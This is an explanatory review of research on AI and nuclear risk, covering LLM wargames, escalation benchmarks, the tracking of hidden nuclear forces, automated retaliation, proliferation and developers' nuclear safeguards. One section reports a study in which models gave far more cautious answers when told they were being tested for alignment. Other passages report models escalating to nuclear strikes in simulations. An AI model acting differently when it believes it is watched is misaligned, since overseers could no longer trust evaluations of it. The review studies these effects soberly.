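Payne suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on human ratings that rewarded restraint, and that this restraint gives way when defeat is close and final. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this. Payne also acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines had different stories from those without, which complicates the comparison. The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and rising powers. Two of the four deadline scenarios threatened the player with destruction or overthrow, and one of them stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these differences as much as to the deadline. But it also escalated in the other two deadline scenarios, one of which was only a contest over mining rights.

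In one game, GPT-5.2 and Gemini played opposing leaders in a scenario called Regime Survival, which had a 20-turn deadline. Each was told that the other side meant to overthrow its government. They had crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 8. Gemini wrote that crossing it "changes the strategic calculus but does not end it". On turn 13, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure and the threat to its existence might bias it towards worst-case readings of the situation.

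On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it signalled a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, and this time it carried them out. It reasoned privately that it was behind on territory, which was all that counted towards victory, and that only one turn would remain. It also expected Gemini to widen its own nuclear attacks. It described its strikes as limited to military targets, away from population centres.

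Gemini had to choose its move without access to GPT-5.2's last signal. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would order an all-out conventional mobilisation, because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced. The accident rule then raised GPT-5.2's action by three rungs, the maximum, which turned a campaign against military targets into an attack on cities, and the game ended.

Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. A simpler explanation is that the model was losing and had run out of turns. Either way, Gemini relied on a long and accurate record of its opponent's behaviour that became misleading as soon as circumstances changed, a mistake human intelligence services have also made.

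### One question at a time

In an August 2026 study, Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Of these, 76 are about how far to escalate in a crisis, and 75 are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country makes the decision and by adding or removing sentences. They gave each prompt to each model five times, for about 380,000 responses.

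Each escalation prompt is a single multiple-choice question with five answers: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The share of responses with a nuclear answer ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in as many as 2 percent of its responses, and Claude never chose to use them.

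Next to Payne's 95 percent, this looks like a flat contradiction. But the two figures count different things. Payne's is a share of games, and an average game had about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions, any one of which could take it over the line. Suppose that each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use:

P(at least one use in a game) = 1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

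With a 10 percent chance per decision, the result would be 96 percent. This only illustrates how a small rate per decision can become a large rate per game. Decisions in a game are not independent, since one side's strike makes another more likely.

Converting the figures would still leave other differences between the studies. A model in the benchmark has no opponent, no past moves to retaliate for and no territory to win. Payne's nuclear categories begin with a mere announcement and include rungs that have no equivalent among the benchmark's five answers. The countries in the benchmark are real, while Payne's are invented. Only GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. The two sets of numbers therefore don't show that models became more peaceful between February and August.

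The benchmark's most useful results show that models often change their answers when given the same prompt again. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43 percent of the time, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency does not guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

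How often the models chose a nuclear answer also depended on which state was acting. The average was 31 percent of responses for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines, and a quarter of the reviewed responses for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The researchers do not call the variation bias, since they have no neutral standard to measure it against. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear answers significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

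A model's behavior in crises is also a poor guide to its other advice. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model almost always advised states against acquiring nuclear weapons.

### A sentence about testing

If adding a few words can change a model's answer, telling it that it is in a test matters more than most other wordings. Chupilkin (2026) measured this in September in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. The experiment covered starting a full-scale conventional or unspecified war and did not mention nuclear weapons. Each of 20 models played a leader who was considering an attack to force another government to change its policy. The prompt rated five factors as low or high, giving 32 combinations: the chance of success, domestic support,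 civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination under each of two conditions, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

The two conditions differed only in whether they started with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average score was 20.7 without this sentence and 7.3 with it. All 20 models scored lower with it, though by very different amounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell by about 5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 27 to almost zero.

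The sentence also changed which factors most influenced the scores. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest influence for 12. This shift appears to have happened mostly because success and domestic support lost influence. The evidence that the models gave more weight to civilian deaths was mixed.

Chupilkin cautions that the results do not prove deception. The sentence both identifies the scenario as a test and suggests what kind of answer the tester wants, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. People also respond to such hints. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a model as safe for military use, because a model that gives reassuring answers in an obvious safety test may not give them in ordinary work.

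The implications for the wargames are less clear. Payne's players got no such sentence, but a crisis between two imaginary superpowers with a fixed list of moves looks a lot like a game. A model that treated the same crisis as real might be more or less cautious than the models in Payne's tournament, and neither experiment can show which.

### Do the rules produce the escalation?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that much of the escalation in AI war games comes from the design of the games. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let them set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The crisis produced some nuclear demonstrations but no war. When they gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, both sides again found a way out, this time without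 demonstrations. League and Dawson had expected escalation from the start, but nuclear weapons came into use only after they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

This is the best direct evidence that the goal of winning can make a restrained player dangerous, but it is limited. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot distinguish their explanation from the alternatives. Their games also differ from Payne's in two ways at once, since their players started without fixed goals and had no menu of moves.

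Payne's scoring does make their suspicion plausible. A side that chose the lower rung lost territory, so conceding always hurt its position and gained it nothing. Nuclear combat wore down both armies, but civilian deaths had no effect on who won. A human player who wanted to win under those rules might well have ignored the eight concessions too.

The rules cannot be the whole explanation, because Jensen and colleagues gave their models no points to win and the models still chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of escalation responses. Panda and Reddie, two specialists in nuclear wargaming, point to the training texts instead. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that the public literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they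 are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and usually keep their doubts private. A model trained on published text would learn the exaggeration. This is a reasonable guess, but Panda and Reddie did not test it.

Fixed menus may also distort the results, because real governments can ask for more information, consult allies or send a private message, and the benchmark offers none of these options. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts and asked for an alternative, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all subjects tested, only one of 40 alternatives had a nuclear element, and many combined existing options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The change made the models somewhat more moderate but did not reverse the main findings, because most alternatives were close to one of the listed answers.

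Neither Payne nor Jensen's team had human players face the same choices as the models, so their studies cannot show that models are more warlike than the officials they might advise. League and Dawson note that wargames also push human players towards action. Panda and Reddie add that a game between models provides data about models but very little about how a crisis between human leaders would unfold.

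One study that did include people found more restraint, although its crises were less extreme. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that students at US universities had received in four simulations, which covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. The models explained their choices mainly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round.

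The models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of first-round decisions and 16 to 33 percent of second-round decisions. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time, and the models did hardly better than that in the second round. They resembled the students more in tone than in their choices. Even a closer match would not have shown that the models' judgement was sound, because the students were not experienced officials.

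The results also date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 was nine months old when Payne's paper came out, and by September Chupilkin was testing Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Payne's study also had only 21 games, so one game can move a model's rate by several percentage points. The exact percentages will probably not last, but the sensitivity to goals, deadlines and wording is more likely to, since several studies have found it with different models and methods.

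### Advice instead of command

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep nuclear weapons under human control. These promises still allow models to give advice. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models were already advising human strategists and shaping their discussions.

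*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives public evidence of demand for such advice by listing US defence contracts for language models that help with planning. Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's model in 2024, proposes courses of action. Thunderforge, a 2025 pilot, uses AI agents for planning and wargaming at the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, with human oversight. The list mentions no nuclear role, but a nuclear crisis is most likely to start with a conventional war between nuclear powers, and conventional planning affects how far such a war escalates.

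Drinkall also ran 90 simulations of conventional conflict with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian targets. Llama did so about 3.5 times per simulation and Gemini about 0.9 times, so the choice of model made a large difference. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a conflict went on. In a real war, such strikes could provoke retaliation that escalates the conflict.

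An AI adviser that tends to escalate could influence a leader who rejects most of its proposals. Military staffs usually present several courses of action. If a model includes a nuclear threat that human planners would have left out, the leader has to consider it, and after a few crises it may start to look like a normal option. Jensen and colleagues worry about this effect. Automation bias would make it worse, particularly when the leader has only minutes to decide.

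An officer who wants support for a nuclear threat could also exploit a model's inconsistency by asking the same question several times and passing on only an answer that supports the threat. The benchmark results suggest that this would sometimes work, since five attempts were enough to get both nuclear and non-nuclear advice on about a quarter of the escalation prompts. Asking several times could also be a safeguard if the officer had to report all the answers.

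Models could also make leaders more cautious. GPT-5.2 lost territory in open-ended games because it was consistently restrained, but an adviser with that habit might be what an angry government needs. The forum critic of Payne's study imagines a system that could question or veto an escalation and never start one. But GPT-5.2 was no longer restrained when time was short and defeat was near, which is when the advice would matter most.

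The studies here mostly measure what models choose. Estimating the added risk also requires knowing how much the models' advice changes what people do, which Jensen and colleagues leave to future research. An experiment could give some officers a model's advice in a simulated crisis, give others none, and compare their decisions. It would have to use the system the officers would actually work with, because a military model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave quite differently from the public version.

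## AI that finds hidden nuclear forces or automates retaliation

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by making one side's second-strike force (the weapons that side would use to retaliate after a nuclear attack) easier to find, even if no one uses AI for advice. If even a few of these weapons are likely to survive a surprise attack, the attacker must expect to lose cities and has little reason to start a war.

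In a 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described the main ways states protect their nuclear weapons. The United States spreads its warheads across hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone. Trucks and submarines survive because the enemy does not know where they are. AI might weaken that protection by picking out faint traces of them in more satellite, radar and acoustic data than human analysts could examine.

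### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, ten survive. The chance that none survives is about 3 in 100,000:

P(no survivors) = 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

An attacker would need a success rate of about 99.3 percent against each of 100 launchers to have a 50 percent chance of destroying them all. Each success would require finding the launcher, tracking it until a weapon arrives, and hitting it. If these three steps were equally reliable, each would have to work about 99.8 percent of the time.

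| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 35% |

The bottom row shows that small nuclear forces are more vulnerable to tracking. Tracking that barely threatens a force of 100 launchers gives an attacker about a one-in-three chance of wiping out a force of ten. Britain usually has a single submarine on patrol, so an enemy would need to find only that one.

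These figures also assume that the launchers' fates are independent, which may not be true. Suppose the attacker has a 10 percent chance of disabling the network that carries orders to all 100 launchers, so that none can fire. Otherwise, it destroys each launcher with a probability of 88.9 percent. The average number of working launchers left is still ten, but the chance that none is left is now about 1 in 10. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, agree that an attack on command networks could in theory disable missiles, submarines and bombers together. But they doubt that this would tempt a state to start a war, because nobody can reliably test such an attack in peacetime. Shared failures can also help the defender, because a disguise that fools the attacker's software once may fool it everywhere, leaving dozens of launchers intact.

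### From better tracking to a first strike

A defender may become alarmed well before its enemy has the near certainty needed to attack, because it does not know how well the enemy can track its weapons. Suppose country A improves its satellites and software, and country B suspects that A can now follow its mobile missiles. In a crisis, B's generals fear losing the missiles, so they send the launchers out of their garrisons and put the crews on higher alert. A detects the movement, which looks much the same whether B wants to hide its missiles or fire them. Fetter and Sankaran warn that A might then see a brief opportunity to strike before the launchers disperse. B knows this, so it has a reason to fire first, and both governments have less time to check whether an alarm is false.

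A might attack without expecting a clean victory if it believes that war is coming anyway and that striking first would reduce its own losses. B might also act on an unjustified fear. Fetter and Sankaran argue that leaders who wrongly believe an enemy has compromised their weapons could take highly destabilising countermeasures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise treats both AI progress and beliefs about it as influences on the nuclear risks that states accept.

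The same satellites can interrupt this sequence. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* points out that up-to-date images can ease fears of an attack that is not coming and help verify treaties. The images are most useful for this before a crisis, while the launchers are still in their garrisons.

### Finding missiles on trucks

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions coincide about 30 percent of the time over land. Using hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that all four were visible at once less than 1 percent of the year. Continuous tracking therefore requires radar, which works at night and through cloud.

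Radar satellites used to be too expensive for this. In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office examined a design with 21 satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to develop and build, but could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each, but each covers roughly a hundredth of the area that one of the large satellites would have, so matching one large satellite would still cost $500 million to $1 billion. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

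Software then has to tell launchers from ordinary traffic. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that if it mistakes only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers, it could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, assuming roughly a million other vehicles per launcher. An attacker could check each suspected launcher again, but the real one may have moved by then.

In a US Air Force experiment, a target-recognition program worked well when conditions matched its training data, which showed a single missile from an oblique angle. When tested on several missiles viewed from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a 90 percent success rate. A general who relied on that figure would badly overestimate the chances that a disarming strike would succeed.

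The defender can make its launchers even harder to find. Crews can camouflage them, set out decoys, jam radars or broadcast fake radio traffic, which generative AI makes easier to produce. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in a vehicle disguised as an ordinary lorry. Researchers can also make recognition software misclassify images by altering them slightly, often without access to the software. Existing countermeasures work against only some versions of this trick. A state may also keep its best disguises for wartime, so the attacker could not train its software to recognise them beforehand.

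*Sensing the Threat* (2026), from SCSP, an American think tank that promotes AI for national security, is much more confident. It calls computer vision a mature technology for tracking launchers and other objects, and blames slow adoption for the US intelligence agencies' continued reliance on human analysts. Private companies have made labelling easy. Asia Times reported that shortly before the Iran war of 2026, the Chinese company MizarVision used AI to label American fighter jets and other forces in satellite images it had bought. But recognising aircraft parked in the open at an air base is much easier than finding a truck whose crew is trying to hide it.

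The war provided a better test. The United States and Israel had destroyed most of Iran's air defences and used AI to help select targets. After five weeks of strikes, US intelligence judged that about half of Iran's missile launchers were intact, possibly including some trapped underground, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN. Ynet's *US intelligence* gives an Israeli estimate that about 25 percent were still operational, excluding buried launchers. According to Israel National News, the US assessed in May that about 75 percent of Iran's mobile launchers had survived.

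Even the lowest estimate is far from the 99.3 percent success rate in the calculation, and the attackers had weeks instead of minutes. But the comparison is imperfect. Politis' *Despite Heavy Strikes, Iran Retains Significant Military Capability* attributes much of the survival to tunnels, so the attackers may have found many of these launchers but failed to destroy them. An attacker with nuclear warheads could also destroy a truck without knowing exactly where it was.

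### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Navies search for them mainly by listening, but modern boats are very quiet and commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier. Winter-Levy says submarines have collided because neither crew detected the other.

An optimistic plan for finding submarines would use AI to combine several weak clues. Sonar might pick up faint machinery noise, a magnetic sensor might detect the steel hull, and a radar satellite might spot a wake. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. Fetter and Sankaran are sceptical about most of these steps. A fast submarine near the surface can raise waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, but one at 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable wave. Conventional magnetic sensors can detect a well-protected submarine only within a few hundred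 metres, and experimental quantum sensors might extend this to a few kilometres.

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. A sensor with a range of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole area continuously would take nearly four million sensors. Software that doubled the range would reduce this to about one million. Even scanning the area only once a day at the 5-kilometre range would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones, all operating continuously.

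Some navies have less ocean to hide in. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Sensors at such points could again give an attacker a temporary advantage. But Russian and Chinese submarines now generally stay closer to home, where their own forces can protect them and interfere with foreign sensors. Navies can also create false targets by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. If an attacker failed to destroy even one submarine, that submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

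### Will hidden forces stay hidden?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors are steadily making nuclear forces harder to hide. *AI and ISR*, an online essay that summarises their case, adds that finding a launcher means separating signal from noise, which machine learning does well. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the nuclear balance by the mid-2030s. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the newsletter writer pimpale says that a counterforce strike, one aimed at an enemy's nuclear weapons, would require large numbers of cheap satellites, more precise missiles, and defences against whatever survives.

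Missile defence could make an attacker much more likely to prevent all retaliation. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, which carry one warhead each, and a 90 percent chance of shooting down each surviving warhead. Together, these give it a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that no warhead gets through is 37 percent, compared with 3 in 100,000 without missile defence. However, no country has shown that it can stop 90 percent of a large attack by intercontinental missiles, and the targeted country could add decoys or warheads.

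Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, because every advance in tracking prompts a countermeasure. They also doubt that a president would trust an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese weapon. They cite Tom Stefanick, a specialist who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Fetter and Sankaran likewise conclude that technologically capable states can probably offset the threat. They add that AI and networks of small satellites could make communication with nuclear forces harder to disrupt.

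The main exception would be AI progress too fast for the other side to respond to. Even then, deploying thousands of satellites and interceptors would take time. Large arsenals therefore look safe from a reliable disarming strike until about 2031. Smaller ones look less safe, and fear of such a strike could cause trouble long before anyone could carry one out.

### Weak points beyond the missiles

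Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. They asked how combinations of AI and other new technologies could make nuclear use more or less likely, and what governments should do. They present the range of answers rather than a consensus. Because they rarely state how many people held a view, the study is better evidence of what experts worry about than of how widely they agree.

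The interviewees' concerns fell into three groups: new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces, new routes to nuclear use, and easier access to nuclear weapons for more states or terrorists. On vulnerabilities, they worried more about the people who operate the missiles and the information leaders rely on than about the missiles themselves. AI could combine data from phones, apps and commercial databases to identify who works with nuclear weapons and how they behave. After a Ukrainian missile killed 89 Russian soldiers on New Year's Day 2023, Russia said that Ukraine had located them through their mobile phones.

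A nuclear force can leave traces in public footage. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used a Chinese state television clip to find a missile training area with silos under inflatable domes, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. AI could search far more footage for such clues than a person could.

One interviewee described "digital decimation", in which an enemy prepares for years to weaken a country's ability to retaliate by 10 percent or more. A 10 percent loss would still leave about 90 of 100 launchers usable. The attack would be more dangerous if combined with others, or if leaders discovered it in a crisis and could not tell how much damage it had done.

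Shaw and colleagues also cite Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russia. Ukraine launched the drones from trucks parked near five air bases and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers, which showed that cheap conventional weapons can reach part of a nuclear force. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it still had its missiles and submarines, and a country with fewer remaining nuclear forces might react differently.

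The interviewees also thought AI could make warning more reliable, make forces harder to disable, and improve verification of arms control. One proposed planting fake profiles of missile officers in databases, so that any attempt to target them would give early warning of an attack.

### Perimeter and the automatic threat

A state that fears losing its leaders or communications in a first strike might automate part of its retaliation. The Soviet Union did this with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had switched the system on, its sensors looked for the radiation, ground shaking and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether its link to the leadership still worked. If it didn't, the system passed the authority to launch to an official in a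 protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision. Some version may still be in service.

Perimeter could in principle make a crisis safer, because leaders who trust that retaliation will happen even if they are killed have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call it a fundamentally defensive system and note that two American writers want the United States to build its own, but they worry that a state might use automation to attack its neighbours.

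A threat to start a nuclear war over a smaller country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine seems to give up the chance to reconsider, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this makes people back down. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO countries if they use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops there. In one version, Vladimir Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed the threat.

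They ran the experiment three times:

| Sample | Design | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | Each saw one version | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Each saw one version, with milder wording | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
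| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | Each saw both versions, in random order | About 39 percent in both | About 9 points higher with automation |

In the 2023 sample, 20 percent strongly opposed military action when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin kept control. Support for action was still between 42 and 47 percent, so automation was far from guaranteeing that Britain would give way. The milder wording in 2024 left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

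The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down but did not make them think a launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have expected backing down to be easier to justify to voters. The MPs also saw both versions, which may have made the purpose of the experiment obvious. Only the first sample clearly showed both effects, so the evidence that automation strengthens a threat is suggestive at best. Real governments would also have to decide whether the machine was really switched on, whereas participants in the experiment were told.

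The danger of an accidental launch is much clearer. If leaders would act on only one false alarm in 1,000, a machine that acted on every alarm would launch by mistake 1,000 times as often. Respondents in the 2023 sample rated an accidental launch as more likely under automation, by more than 13 points. The MPs' ratings showed no significant difference, which is worrying because they might have to judge such a system.

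Perimeter left the decision to launch to an official, and only after it had detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and lost contact with the leadership. The imagined Russian system would fire when it detected conventional aircraft, so a faulty radar or a misread training flight could start a nuclear war. An override would reduce that danger, but it would also make the threat less believable to an enemy who knew about it, so a government that wanted to frighten its opponents would have a reason to leave it out.

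## Nuclear terrorism, hacking and faked attacks

Someone might also use AI to cause a nuclear disaster on purpose. A group could ask a language model for help building a weapon, hackers could break into the computers that nuclear forces depend on, and almost anyone could fake an attack or an order during a crisis. The resources needed range from a laptop and a few hours for a fake video to the kind of state program that has built every nuclear weapon so far.

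### Help with building a weapon

Nine states have nuclear weapons. For other states, the main obstacle to building them is obtaining fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Producing it takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore concentrates on accounting for this material and checking that states have not diverted any to a secret programme. The necessary knowledge is easier to acquire. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy specialist Ankit Panda writes that scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, knew before the first test in 1945 that no essential secret protected the technology. The physics was becoming widely known, and a determined state could work out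 the engineering.

A terrorist group could not realistically run such a plant, so it would have to steal or buy the material, which is the hardest step. It would also need special equipment, a safe place to work and people with practical experience, and it would have to keep all this secret for months or years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists and was interested in nuclear weapons, but it never came close to having one. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas instead. The cult could have learned a lot from a language model, but it would still have had to obtain the material.

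Suppose, as an invented example, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting enough material before 2031, and that a group with the material has a 10 percent chance of making a working bomb. If AI doubled the chance of making a working bomb, the overall chance would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. If better security then halved the chance of theft, the overall chance would return to 1 in 10,000. One such bomb could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people, but it would not cause a global catastrophe unless the government under attack blamed another nuclear state and struck back.

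AI could matter more to a state that already has nuclear material, buildings and engineers but few weapons specialists. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that language models may soon replace some of the skilled staff a state needs to design a bomb and hide the work. They point out that the final stage, turning the material into a weapon, can take place in small laboratories, which are much harder to detect than the plants that produce the material.

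They describe the contest as a simple difference:

advantage of the hider = ability to conceal − ability to detect

Allison and Herzog start the hider at 20 and detection at 50. These values are assumptions based on a general view that detection is ahead today, and the model is not offered as a forecast. Their more useful point is that commercial demand pushes AI forward steadily, while governments tend to improve detection in jumps after a scare, such as the discovery in 1991 of an Iraqi programme that inspectors had largely missed. AI also improves detection, as intelligence agencies and inspectors use it to search satellite images and trade records.

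Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who also wrote for the Federation of American Scientists, doubts that AI will do much to spread nuclear weapons. Software that speeds up warhead design needs data on how warheads perform, and the United States has the most because it has tested the most. Russia, Britain and France could benefit too, so in Long's view "the rich will get richer". He sees China as the main possible exception, because it has the money and computers but fewer past tests. His argument is convincing for advanced warheads but weaker for a first, simple bomb, which needs less data. A state would still need the fissile material to build one.

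AI is therefore unlikely to enable a state that starts from nothing today to build a bomb by 2031. For a state that is already close to having one, AI might shorten the last and least visible stage of the work. Rivals that feared this would have a reason to attack earlier and on weaker evidence, which is how some critics described the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025.

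### What AI companies test and block

AI developers publish much less about nuclear weapons than about biological ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons closely but puts nuclear and radiological ones in a lower "research category", for risks that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore rates the new models on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but every test in it concerns biology or chemistry. Google's safety framework does cover nuclear information, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

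Companies have a fair reason for this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also lists the need for fissile material and specialised equipment as physical barriers. A company that wrote its own test of nuclear weapons knowledge would have trouble grading the answers, and publishing them would be unwise.

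Anthropic relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains US warheads, to test its models for nuclear risks. The agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it runs no nuclear tests of its own, receives only high-level results and guidance from the agency, and does not publish them. Outsiders therefore have to take the nuclear results on trust. In the same card, Anthropic sets a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and judges that current models fall short of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1,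 from September, sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons.

One public experiment did include nuclear scenarios. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an Amazon model before its release. They asked people with little relevant training to plan attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group used the model from the start, another had only ordinary internet search, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

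The model gave a confirmed, material advantage over public tools only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive contamination without a nuclear explosion. They could terrify a city but would kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb. The lack of a confirmed effect for nuclear weapons offers limited reassurance, because the nuclear scenario covered acquisition and smuggling but not building a weapon. The participants only wrote plans, and someone with a good plan for obtaining fissile material would still be far from having any.

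Governments and companies have also begun to block dangerous conversations with AI. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, built with the NNSA, that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that separate weapons development from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into software and tested it on artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

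Those three figures are consistent only if about 73 percent of the 300 test prompts were harmful, which leaves about 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as nearly 4 percent. Harmful conversations are rare in real use, so most flags could be false, as with missile warnings. If 10 in every 100,000 nuclear conversations were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, only about one flag in 100 would be real.

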